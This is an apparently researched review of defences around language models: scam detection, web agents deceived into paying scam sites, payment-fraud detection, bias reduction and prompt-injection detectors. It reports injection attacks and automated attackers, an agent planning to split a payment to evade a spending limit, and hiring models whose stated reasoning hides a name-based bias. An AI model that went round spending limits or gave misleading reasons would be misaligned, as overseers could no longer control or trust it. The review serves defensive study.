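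The choice of base model matters in phishing detection as well. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues (2026) trained several models on the same three email collections. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of phishing caught. On the combined test set, fine-tuning raised Gemma 2 9B's F1 from 0.50 to 0.91, but Llama 3.1 8B's only from 0.59 to 0.66.

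### Both approaches on the same data

Topcuoglu and colleagues tested both adding text to the prompt and fine-tuning, using messages from the same collection. With a plain prompt, Llama 3.1 8B labelled 50% of messages correctly as scam, clean or uncertain. This rose to 57% when the prompt included a list of common warning signs, and to 51% when it instead included safety ratings for any links in the message. Fine-tuning on 1,200 examples gave 55%.

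Fine-tuning probably helped more than the raw scores suggest. It scored slightly lower than the list of warning signs, but the two were tested on different sets of messages. The prompts were tested on the full collection, in which 47% of messages were scams, and the fine-tuned model was tested on 300 messages divided equally between the three labels. A model that labelled every message a scam would score 47% on the full collection and 33% on the smaller set.

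Outside facts can mislead a model. With the link ratings, GPT-4 Turbo identified 11% of scams, down from 83% without them, perhaps because it treated the absence of a dangerous link as a sign of safety.

In *ORACLE*, Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026) varied retrieval and training separately. Their system monitors phone use for scams that develop over several days, such as a job offer in a chat group that leads the victim to install an app and then make bank transfers. A small model, Qwen3-4B, reads ten events at a time. The system also retrieves earlier events involving the same people or accounts, using short lessons from past scams to choose the most relevant events. To test the system, they inserted events from real victims' reports into ordinary records of app use.

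Gao and colleagues trained the small model by distillation. A larger teacher model receives the early events and a note about how the scam later developed. The small model doesn't receive the note but learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which builds some of that hindsight into its weights.

The table shows how each part affected the results. The hit rate is the share of scams the system flagged at least once while they were in progress. The false alert rate measures alarms raised outside the scam.

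| Retrieval | Training | Hit rate | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Distillation | 48.6% | 22.5% |
| Earlier events only | Distillation | 56.9% | 21.1% |
| Earlier events and evolving lessons | Distillation | 63.8% | 14.8% |
| Earlier events and evolving lessons | Reinforcement learning | 61.2% | 16.1% |
| Earlier events and evolving lessons | Ordinary fine-tuning | 43.7% | 34.3% |

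Ordinary fine-tuning with full retrieval did worse than distillation with no retrieval, so retrieval did not make up for weaker training. Retrieval still raised the distilled model's hit rate by 15 points. That figure may overstate the value of retrieval, because the model was trained to use retrieved events and then tested without them. The experiment also did not include an untrained Qwen3-4B, which is necessary for comparing retrieval with training directly.

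### New scams

A store has its clearest advantage when scams change, because an operator can add a newly reported scam within minutes, without retraining the detector. If a bank changes its rules for contacting customers, the operator only needs to replace a document.

Gao and colleagues tested this by leaving three types of scam out of training, including fake shopping services and fraudulent trades in online games. The hit rate was 64.2% on familiar types and 48.7% on the new ones. They then used a fifth of the new cases to update the memory and the lessons, without changing any weights, and tested on the rest. The hit rate rose to 56.4%, recovering about half of the drop. The update clearly helped, but they did not try retraining the model on the same cases, which might have helped more.

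Fine-tuned detectors can lose much of their accuracy on unfamiliar messages. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small older language model, and it classified 59% of their test messages correctly but only 39% of 59,991 messages from a security company. Llama 3.1 70B, which they only prompted, scored about 60% on both sets. Llama is hundreds of times larger than BERT, so fine-tuning may not be the main reason for the difference. Some trained detectors do stay accurate over time. *PP3D* (2025) describes one that uses images of web pages and caught 97.8% of scam pages collected well after its training, with 1% false positives.

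### Models that help fraudsters

Stopping a model from writing scams is like stopping a jailbreak, except that the request can look ordinary. A fraudster may ask for a polite reminder about an unpaid invoice, and neither a guard model nor the model's own training can reveal whether the invoice exists.

Two of the research teams used models to produce scams. Chang and colleagues had one make scam messages sound more legitimate. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Fraud-R1*, used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to write messages for a benchmark of 8,564 cases. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes added a notice that a message was a training exercise, which the researchers removed. Neither team measured how often models refuse such requests or whether a defence would help. The evidence on jailbreaks suggests that a guard could block openly fraudulent requests if its developers wrote rules for them. Detecting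 fraud behind a request that looks harmless would probably require other evidence, such as an account that produces hundreds of invoices for unrelated companies.

### Agents that spend money

Yang and colleagues tested 15 models as targets of their scam messages. When a model asked for more details, the scammer sent further messages that built credibility, created urgency and then appealed to emotion. A model passed if it identified the fraud within four rounds. GPT-4o passed 77% of the tests with fake job offers when it acted as a general assistant, but 1% when the system prompt told it to play a particular person. Some of this drop may come from the model playing a trusting character, but an agent that acts for a user often receives a similar prompt. These models are now old, and the study tested no defences.

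In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models as web-browsing agents. They rebuilt 363 scam websites in 26 languages, mostly based on reported ones, and 53 legitimate sites. Each agent received an ordinary task, such as booking a rental, and counted as deceived if it completed the payment or other final step on a scam site. The deception rate ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Agents were deceived in 28% of scams designed to obtain a payment, but in only 2% of those designed to obtain passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet.

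The agents could usually recognize scams. When asked directly whether a site was a scam, they identified 97% of the scam sites, and 95% of those that had deceived them. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had named a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned paying a private owner a deposit that, according to the site, would not count towards the rental, and then paid it. Agents that voiced concern mostly cited the user's request as their reason for continuing.

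Better scam detection alone would probably not protect an agent, which also has to act on its suspicions. In a sentence added to the user's request, Wu and colleagues warned agents that some websites may be scams and told them to check before paying or sharing details. Across three models, this cut deception by 24 percentage points and reduced task completion on legitimate sites by 3 points. Telling agents that the payments were real and irreversible made almost no difference. Training agents to stop and ask the user when a site adds unexpected terms might also work, but Wu and colleagues did not test this.

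The warning was tested under favourable conditions, because every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the final step. The researchers had to add that sign to about half of the sites. Real fraud may show no sign at all. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) studied agents that pay for online services automatically, including cases where a genuine seller delivers the service but charges too much. They tested a set of detectors on artificial transactions based on real payment data, covering 20 kinds of fraud. The detectors did no better than chance on eight of them.

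The detectors flagged 3% of overcharging cases, compared with 6.5% of honest sessions. Even among honest purchases, 14.6% cost at least 15% more than the quoted price. According to Srivastava and Paul, catching more of the overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic. Checks against a reliable record did much better. Comparing the claimed identity with the authenticated one caught every mismatch, and checking for duplicate charges caught every seller who provoked repeat payments.

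Defences against other threats may not transfer to payments. Srivastava and Paul ran the jailbreak detectors from garak, a widely used security scanner, on agents' written reasoning. The detectors flagged a standard jailbreak but missed every payment-related case, including an agent's plan to split a payment into three to stay under a spending limit. A language model used as a judge caught 26% of such cases on average, with a false positive rate of 13.3%. Srivastava and Paul see more promise in comparing each price with a record kept outside the transaction, because a dishonest seller could change that record only by raising the advertised price for every buyer.

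## Which side reduces social bias more?

Two studies point in opposite directions on whether prompts or changes inside the model reduce social bias more. In BiasFreeBench, a test of question answering, prompts reduced bias more than training did. In a hiring test, prompts failed once the details became realistic, but editing the model's activations worked. Both studies compared many decisions because a single answer, unlike a payment, can't be checked against an outside record. If a model rejects one job applicant, nobody can tell from that decision alone whether the applicant's race mattered.

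The results are compatible. Prompts seem to work best where the model is free to say it can't tell. Activation editing has better evidence where the model must make a decision about a person, though that evidence comes mainly from one study.

### Prompts and training in BiasFreeBench

Xu, He and colleagues compared four prompting methods with four training methods on six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They also tried the prompts on GPT-4o-mini. All four prompting methods are input-side:

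- Self-Awareness adds a warning about a type of bias to the question.
- Chain-of-thought prompting asks the model to reason step by step about how to avoid bias.
- Self-Reflection asks the model to check its first answer for bias and answer again.
- Self-Help has the model rewrite the question to remove bias, then answer the new version in a fresh conversation.

The weight-side methods were supervised fine-tuning, DPO, task vector subtraction, and Safe RLHF, a form of reinforcement learning that scores helpfulness and harm separately.

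The study measured bias in two settings. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, supplied 15,678 questions that lack the information needed to answer them. One describes a grandfather and granddaughter trying to book a cab and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The prompt names only the two people, but the model can reply that it doesn't know. The Bias-Free Score counts both that reply and any answer that goes against the stereotype as successes. The other setting, FairMT-Bench, has 10,195 conversations of five turns each. It has no reference answers, so three automated judges vote on whether the model's last reply is biased, and the score is the share of replies they consider unbiased. The judges agreed with human reviewers 94% of the time.

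Llama-3.1-8B scored 52.4% on BBQ with no intervention. Its average score was 78.4% across prompting methods and 59.9% across training methods. These averages include some methods that no engineer would choose, so the table also gives the best method of each kind.

| Model | No method | Prompting average | Training average | Best prompt | Best training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 78.4% | 59.9% | 95.5% (Self-Help) | 82.8% (task vector) |
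| Mistral-7B | 81.2% | 91.8% | 76.1% | 92.6% (chain of thought) | 90.0% (task vector) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.3% | 68.2% | 47.8% | 87.2% (chain of thought) | 64.6% (task vector) |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 53.9% | 72.8% | 61.4% | 85.5% (Self-Help) | 93.9% (task vector) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46.8% | 76.6% | 49.0% | 96.1% (chain of thought) | 53.5% (DPO) |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3% | 80.8% | 44.5% | 92.0% (chain of thought) | 47.3% (task vector) |

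Prompting also had the higher average on FairMT-Bench for all six models, although on Llama the lead was only 86.3% to 83.5%. Different prompts worked on different benchmarks. On Llama, Self-Help added 43 points on BBQ but only 2 on FairMT-Bench, where rewriting a long conversation sometimes changed its meaning. The simple warning barely changed Llama's BBQ score but raised its FairMT-Bench score from 76.8% to 89.2%.

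Task vectors were the best training method on five of the six models in BBQ, and on DeepSeek-LLM-7B they beat every prompt. They also damaged the models' other abilities the most. Accuracy on COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, fell from 94% to 60% on Llama and from 94% to 79% on DeepSeek-LLM-7B. Fine-tuning and DPO lowered it by at most 2 points. Xu, He and colleagues ran these ability tests only on the trained models, so their results don't show whether prompts also reduce these abilities.

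All the trained models were small. In a further experiment with five sizes of Qwen2.5, prompting worked better on larger models, while training had about the same effect at every size.

### The value of a non-committal answer

Much of the improvement on BBQ came from models declining to choose. With Self-Help, Llama's share of non-committal answers rose from 25% to 93%. Declining is correct for these questions, but the test contains no questions that have an answer, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

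Xu, He and colleagues also rescored the answers with half credit for declining, which follows BBQ's original metric more closely. On Llama, this cut prompting's lead over training from 18.5 points to 5.9. However, this scoring leaves less room to improve, because a model that correctly declines every question scores only 50%. Prompting closed about 69% of the gap between the original model's score and 50%, and training closed about 10%, so prompting leads under both scoring rules.

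The training data put most of the weight-side methods at a disadvantage. All except Safe RLHF trained on StereoSet, a different collection from BBQ, which pairs a sentence with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation. After "The physicist was getting ready to go to work", for example, the preferred continuation describes a young woman. No preferred continuation points out that information is missing. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama's share of non-committal answers fell from 25% to 13% and its share of anti-stereotyped answers rose from 28% to 39%, while stereotyped answers stayed at 48%. The model had learned from its examples to give definite answers against the stereotype, and these mostly replaced non-committal answers, which were already acceptable. StereoSet also covers only race, gender, religion and profession, whereas the BBQ questions include age and disability. A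 fairer test would train models to decline to answer when information is missing and to answer otherwise.

Prompts can fail at the second of these tasks. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, tested models on BBQ questions with and without the information needed to answer them, and offered "unknown" as an option. Adding a short phrase about bias to the prompt raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on the unanswerable questions from 36% to 90%, but lowered it on the answerable ones from 77% to 17%, because the model now chose "unknown" 77% of the time. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 79% to 98% on unanswerable questions and lowered it from 89% to 71% on answerable ones. BBQ's standard bias score ignores "unknown" answers when the context is clear, so Mistral's score on the answerable questions improved slightly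 despite the drop in accuracy.

Yang and colleagues conclude that the models evade the question rather than reason better about bias. In a separate task, Llama-2-7B-Chat labelled over 90% of unbiased answers as biased, which suggests it reacted to the topic. But evasion may not be the whole explanation, because the added phrase also evened out Mistral's choices when the researchers removed the "unknown" option. Without the phrase, Mistral gave stereotyped answers 57% of the time and anti-stereotyped ones 42%, compared with 47% and 46% with it. The phrase also cut accuracy on answerable questions from 88% to 66%, so the model may have guessed more often.

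### The hiring test

Karvonen and Marks gave models the same CV several times, changing only the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white, male or female candidate. They used 111 real CVs from information technology and measured the gap in interview rates between groups. If a model recommends an interview for 45 of 100 CVs with Black candidates' names and 40 of the same CVs with white candidates' names, the gap is 5 percentage points.

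The models also received one of four anti-bias prompts, which ranged from a brief reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs on fair hiring. The main results are averages across the four prompts. In the simple version of the test, these prompts kept the racial gap below about 2 points on all four open models.

The gaps grew when Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might include. Adding Meta's name, office locations and a description of its culture from its careers page raised the gap on Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the decision removed the gaps in these commercial models, but they returned when the prompt also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in the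 study was 12 points.

Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page was the cause, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. Material from Palantir, a software company, also produced gaps in the same direction. One of the anti-bias prompts explicitly forbade favouring historically disadvantaged groups, so the models were not simply following instructions, but the study doesn't establish what caused the gaps.

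The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They then examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet had changed its decision when the name changed, and again found none. In one example, Claude accepted "Tamika Williams" and rejected "Todd Baker" on identical qualifications. Claude mentioned the CV's dated format and the candidate's government background in both explanations, but treated them as minor for Williams and decisive for Baker. An employer who read only one of the explanations would have no reason to suspect bias.

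The weight-side method was affine editing, which moves each activation to the midpoint between two groups along a chosen direction. Karvonen and Marks found the race and gender directions using short synthetic scenarios, then applied the edit to every token at every layer while the model read the real CVs. Gaps fell below 1 point in most cases and below 2.5 points in all of them. The directions therefore worked on texts very different from the scenarios used to find them.

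General knowledge usually declined only slightly, with MMLU scores falling by 0.1 points on Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 on Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 on Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 on Gemma-3 12B. But the edit also changed how many candidates got interviews. On Gemma-3 12B, the average acceptance rate in the realistic setting rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. That correction probably doesn't explain the whole rise, since closing even a 12-point racial gap entirely by accepting more white candidates would raise the average by only 6 points. An employer would need to recheck how selective the model is after editing it.

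Other attempts at this kind of editing have done less well. Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan, cited by Karvonen and Marks, removed race-related activations from two small models. Bias fell by about half, but the method transferred poorly to prompts with a different layout.

### Can the two results be reconciled?

The two studies tested almost none of the same methods. BiasFreeBench didn't include activation editing, and the hiring study didn't include fine-tuning. The hiring prompts most resemble Self-Awareness, which barely helped Llama on BBQ. Asking for reasoning helped in both studies, but in the hiring study, the instruction to be selective undid its effect.

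The tasks also differ in ways that make prompts more effective on BBQ than in CV screening. In a BBQ question, the model compares two people from different groups, so a warning about bias is clearly relevant, and the model can decline to choose. In a CV, the name is one detail among hundreds of words, and the model has to answer yes or no, so a slight preference may decide a close case.

The two measures also define bias differently. A model that always chose the Black or female candidate could get a perfect Bias-Free Score but would show a large gap on the hiring test. A method that overcorrects for bias can therefore score very well on BiasFreeBench.

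The hiring test allows a direct comparison, because Karvonen and Marks used the same CVs with edited and unedited models. But both sets of models read an anti-bias prompt, so the results show what editing adds to a prompt, not how well it works alone. The main results also include no realistic test without such a prompt, so the prompts may have reduced the gaps without closing them.

For a chatbot that answers general questions, the evidence favours a prompt that asks for reasoning about bias, provided the operator checks that the model still answers questions that have an answer. For decisions about individuals, the evidence favours activation editing, if the operator has access to the model's internals. Customers of GPT-4o or Claude don't have that access, so a practical step for them is to measure gaps using their own job descriptions and instructions.

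### Weight editing and neuron editing

The training methods in BiasFreeBench are not the only ways to change a model's weights. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BIASEDIT*, trained small editor networks that calculate changes to a few of a model's layers. Each training example has three versions of a sentence, such as "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys" with "soft", "determined" or "fish" in the gap. The loss is

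L = KL(P(s) ‖ P(a)) + KL(P(a) ‖ P(s)) + λ KL(P₀(m) ‖ P(m)),

where s, a and m are the stereotyped, anti-stereotyped and meaningless versions, P₀ and P are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The first two terms push the model to find "soft" and "determined" equally likely. The last keeps its view of "fish" unchanged, which helps preserve its general grasp of language.

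Llama-3-8B preferred the stereotype in 72% of gender examples before editing and 49% after, where 50% is ideal. Across four models and three types of bias, the edited models scored between 46% and 57%. However, editing also reduced how often Llama preferred a meaningful sentence to a meaningless one by 10 to 13 percentage points, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim of little or no harm to language ability. The test also measured only the probabilities of given sentences, so a model that rates two sentences equally could still write stereotyped answers.

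Pan, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Bias, Doing Better*, compared BiasEdit with prompting, fine-tuning, activation steering and their own method, KnowBias. KnowBias starts from the observation that a model can often recognise a biased belief and still produce biased text. The researchers ask it 45 yes-or-no questions, such as whether race influences problem-solving skills, and estimate how much each neuron contributes to the right answer:

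contribution = h · ∫₀¹ (∂P/∂h at γh) dγ,

where h is the neuron's normal activation and P is the probability of the right answer. The integral averages the neuron's effect on P as its activation rises from zero to normal. KnowBias then multiplies the activations of the neurons that contribute most, by a factor of 2 or 3.5 depending on the model. These made up at most 0.21% of all neurons in the three main models. Because it edits activations, KnowBias is a weight-side method.

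The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B. The rank is each method's average position among the eight methods on measures of gender, race and religious bias, where 1 is best. Accuracy is the average over four tests of reasoning and science. A range means the method has a separate version for each of the three types of bias.

| Method | Type | Average bias rank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 66.6% |
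| Self-Debiasing | Prompting | 4.0 | 55.0% |
| ReGiFT | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 3.9 | 59.0% |
| BiasAware PEFT | Fine-tuning of a few weights | 3.9 | 42.2–64.8% |
| LFTF | Fine-tuning of one block | 5.8 | 66.5% |
| BiasEdit | Weight editing | 4.2 | 50.0–64.6% |
| FairSteer | Activation steering | 6.4 | 66.9% |
| CRISPR | Removal of neurons | 5.6 | 59.6–65.5% |
| KnowBias | Amplification of neurons | 2.3 | 63.7% |

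In Pan and colleagues' tests, prompting was about as effective as the better fine-tuning methods, which is a less favourable result than in BiasFreeBench. It also reduced accuracy by more than 11 points, an effect that BiasFreeBench didn't measure. FairSteer and LFTF preserved accuracy but ranked lowest for reducing bias, so working on activations doesn't guarantee success. BiasEdit reduced accuracy far more than in its original paper, which reported drops of at most 5 points on three tests. The two papers' tests partly overlap, but the original compared the probabilities of possible answers, while Pan and colleagues had the models generate answers.

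KnowBias had the best average rank on all three main models, but ranks can exaggerate small differences. On Llama-3.2-3B, the gender bias score for ambiguous BBQ questions was −0.0066 with no method and −0.0018 with KnowBias, where zero means no bias. That difference is smaller than the margin of error, which was about 0.007 for both scores. Pan and colleagues also chose some of KnowBias's settings using StereoSet, one of the benchmarks in the ranking. Nobody has tried the method on the hiring test, where the models failed to act on explicit reminders about bias.

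### Removing names, and when group membership matters

An employer could have software delete names and pronouns from a CV before a model reads it. This input-side defence removes any gap that the names themselves cause, but other details can reveal the same information. Karvonen and Marks tested this by anonymising CVs and adding membership of a college's alumni network. They used two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, and two colleges with mostly white students, Georgetown and Emory, which are in the same cities and of broadly similar standing.

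The open models favoured candidates linked to the historically Black colleges, even with an anti-bias prompt. Editing the race direction, which came from a separate dataset, greatly reduced the gap, so the models had probably inferred race from the college names, although these can also signal other things, such as prestige. Software could delete the colleges too, but that would remove information an employer may legitimately want. Activation editing can reduce a college's racial signal while leaving its name on the page.

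In other tasks, a model needs to know which group a person belongs to. A medical assistant should consider sex when advising on cervical screening, and a question about religious dietary rules cannot be answered without knowing the religion. Employers also need demographic data to check their decisions for gaps between groups. Deleting such details from every input, or training a model to ignore them everywhere, would make these tasks harder.

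Pan and colleagues tested difference awareness, which is whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.24 with no debiasing method, between 0.20 and 0.22 with BiasEdit, and 0.33 with KnowBias. A second score, which measures whether the model makes such distinctions only where they are appropriate, rose from 0.23 to 0.47 with KnowBias. The questions came from BBQ, so the results provide little evidence about medicine or law.

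Karvonen and Marks intended their edit to neutralise race and gender in hiring decisions without erasing the concepts, but they did not test it on tasks that depend on those concepts. Since the edit acts only while the model is running, an operator could switch it on for CV screening and leave it off for medical questions. BiasEdit changes the stored weights, so it would affect both tasks unless the operator kept an unedited copy of the model.

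## How do defences fail when inputs differ from those they were built on?

In the hiring study, anti-bias prompts that worked on simple CV tests failed once the prompt included ordinary details about the employer. This was distribution shift, which, unlike an adaptive attack, happens without anyone trying to defeat the defence. A defence that worked well one month may start making mistakes the next because the company has started serving a new country, or because its customers have begun pasting in code instead of prose.

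Harmless inputs also change, and a defence can mistake unfamiliar ones for harmful ones. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that the Chinese security company Sangfor runs for its customers. When requests used an unfamiliar role-play framing, the guard flagged 97% of the harmful ones but also 67% of the harmless ones. A test that included only attacks would have shown the high detection rate and missed the false alarms.

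### Leaving out a whole dataset

Developers usually test a detector by pooling several public datasets, training on a random part of the pool and testing on the rest, so the detector has already seen examples from every dataset in the test. Fomin (2026) argues in *When Benchmarks Lie* that this hides a serious weakness. Emails from the company Enron, for example, are a common source of harmless text. A detector can score well on them by learning that anything formatted like an Enron email is harmless, but this doesn't help it classify emails from elsewhere.

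Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The developer trains the detector on all but one of the datasets, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin tested a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B this way, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets covered jailbreaks, prompt injections, plainly harmful requests and ordinary messages.

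Fomin measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the usual kind of test, the probe's AUC was 0.996, so it put 4 in 1,000 such pairs in the wrong order. When whole datasets were left out of training, its AUC fell to 0.912, or 88 wrong pairs in 1,000. In the same test, the AUC fell by 0.080 for a probe on Gemma-3-27B, and by 0.154 and 0.165 for probes on two small Qwen models. All of these probes had scored above 0.99 in the usual test.

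Results varied widely between datasets. Accuracy on one mixed collection of attacks and harmless prompts fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, but on another only from 97.9% to 96.7%. On the Enron emails, the false positive rate rose from under 1% to about 17%, although the two tests used different samples. Results on one model were also a poor guide to results on another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in tool outputs, but the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

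To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, each of which ideally corresponds to one concept. A detector trained on these features gives each feature j a weight wⱼ. Fomin retrained it with each dataset i left out and calculated

rⱼ = min over i of (wⱼ without dataset i / wⱼ with all datasets).

An rⱼ near 1 means that the feature is useful whichever datasets are present. One feature that had looked like a strong sign of an attack kept only 3% of its weight when a single dataset was left out. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its rⱼ is below 0.5. By this rule, 28% of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma, although the share ranges from 14% to 56% as the cut-off moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

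Removing all 14 of these shortcuts on Llama changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the drop in AUC. Seven standard corrections, including reweighting the training data, did not close the gap either. The directions in activation space that identify a dataset partly overlap with the ones that identify an attack, so removing the dataset directions also damages the attack directions.

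Guard models that read only text also do worse on new material. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared guard models' accuracy on public benchmarks with their accuracy on 145 newly written prompts, many of which framed a request as part of someone's job. Every guard did worse on the new prompts, and Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell by 57.2 points. The new prompts were probably also harder, so this figure probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity.

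### Legal text, code and formatting

In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested how well prompt injection detectors work on specialised subjects. They compared two designs trained on the same general text. One counts words and word pairs and gives each a weight, and the other is a fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, a small neural language model. Each subject had 250 attacks and 250 harmless texts.

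| Subject | DistilBERT: attacks caught | DistilBERT: false positives | Word counts: attacks caught | Word counts: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 99.9% | 0.2% | 98.8% | 0% |
| Finance | 100% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| Law | 99.2% | 25.4% | 96.8% | 25.2% |
| Code | 43.5% | 2.9% | 91.6% | 0.4% |

The main contrast is between subjects, although Shire and Kim describe the two designs as failing in opposite ways. On code, DistilBERT missed more than half of the attacks, while the simpler detector caught most of them. On legal text, both caught nearly every attack but flagged about a quarter of the harmless passages. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate on legal text, 25.4%, is a rough estimate because it varied widely between training runs. A single score for "specialised text" would combine a security problem with a nuisance to users, so the operator would not know which to fix.

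Formatting caused more false alarms than subject matter did. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts about security and wrapped them in JSON (a common data format), buried them in other text, or added an official-looking prefix. Both detectors then flagged almost 80% of them. These prompts were already difficult for the detectors, which flagged 41% and 47% of the larger set the prompts came from. The formatting roughly doubled that error rate.

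A stronger detector, based on the DeBERTa model, had an F1 of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test data but flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold helped little because the detector gave high scores to the prompts it wrongly flagged. A higher threshold could reduce the false positive rate on these prompts only to about 23% before F1 fell below 0.95.

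Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless prompts about security to the training data. False positives fell from 48% to 0.1% on similar prompts they had written for the test, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on prompts from public collections. Varying the number of added prompts between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. They did not try adding prompts that resembled the public ones, which might have worked.

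### Shortcuts in trained models

Weight-side training can produce the same kind of error. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, gave harmless tasks to versions of Llama 3 and Mistral trained with StruQ and SecAlign. They report that the models learned shortcuts based on position, trigger words and topic, but only the evidence for position is good.

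To test the effect of position, Li and colleagues put two unrelated exam questions in one prompt and asked for both answers. On questions from MMLU, the original Mistral model gave no usable answer to the second question 2% of the time. This rose to 62% with StruQ and 90% with SecAlign, although both versions nearly always answered the first question. Li and colleagues call these failures refusals, but they counted any reply from which they could not extract an answer, so the model may have ignored the question. Ignoring it would fit the training, which rewards the model for leaving an added instruction unanswered. If a user asks for two things in one message, the model might do only one.

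The Llama results look similar, with StruQ failing on the second question 90% of the time and SecAlign 34%, but they are weaker evidence. The Llama prompt put the second question in the slot reserved for untrusted data, where a model with this training is supposed to ignore instructions, whereas the Mistral prompt included both questions in the user's own request.

Li and colleagues tested the effect of trigger words with 113 harmless prompts, each containing three words common in attacks. The paper reports that false alarms rose by 40 to 50 points, but only in two external guards, not in the fine-tuned models. ProtectAI flagged 14% of ordinary prompts and 54% of those with trigger words, and LakeraGuard flagged 9% and 59%. The two sets contained different prompts, but Li and colleagues also deleted the trigger words from the second set. ProtectAI's rate then fell to 24%, but LakeraGuard's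 fell only to 48%, so something other than those words caused most of LakeraGuard's false alarms. The fine-tuned models flagged at most 16% of the prompts with trigger words, but this test asked them to detect injections, a task they weren't trained for.

The claim about topics rests on a drop in average accuracy across three sets of exam questions, for example from 23.3% to 10.1% for Mistral with SecAlign. However, five of the six averages in this comparison match those from the two-question test, so they seem to measure the position effect again and provide little evidence about unfamiliar topics.

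### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

Training on more attacks may not prevent such shortcuts. Zorz (November 2026) reported in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that agents trained on a larger set of injections were easier to hijack than agents trained on a smaller set.

This report is based on *PIPETTE* (2026), in which He, Wang and colleagues ran two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small models on 560 practice tasks and collected every injection that worked. They then trained each model on each collection, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They tested the models on 40 tasks from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not in the training data. The table shows the success rate of the most successful attack.

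| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% |

PISmith found 7,132 working injections on Qwen, compared with RL-Hammer's 4,282, but on Llama the two collections were almost the same size. The larger collection gave the worse result in three of the four rows. With 40 tasks, though, only the first row shows a sizeable difference (19 hijacked tasks compared with 11), and the other rows differ by one or two tasks. The collections also came from different attackers, so they differ in more than size. Two of the three test attacks were adaptive, so the test does not measure distribution shift alone. The study gives good reason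 to doubt that a large number of attacks guarantees protection, but it does not establish that more attacks make a model less safe.

He and colleagues think the two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers have mechanisms to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. To measure variety in strategy, they had a language model describe how each injection worked, then reduced the descriptions to a short list of recurring strategies. They scored how well each list explained a new attack, from 0 to 1. On a set of unseen injections, the score for RL-Hammer's list levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen, and the score for PISmith's stopped improving early in training.

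PIPETTE, their own system, gives its attacker an extra reward:

reward = success × (1 − score),

where success is 1 if the injection works and 0 if it does not. A working injection with a score of 0.9 earns 0.1, and one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.8, so repeating a known strategy brings almost nothing. PIPETTE's list eventually reached a score of about 0.60 on Qwen. Adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against agents trained with the full system, which also uses a different training method for the agent, so variety may not deserve all the credit.

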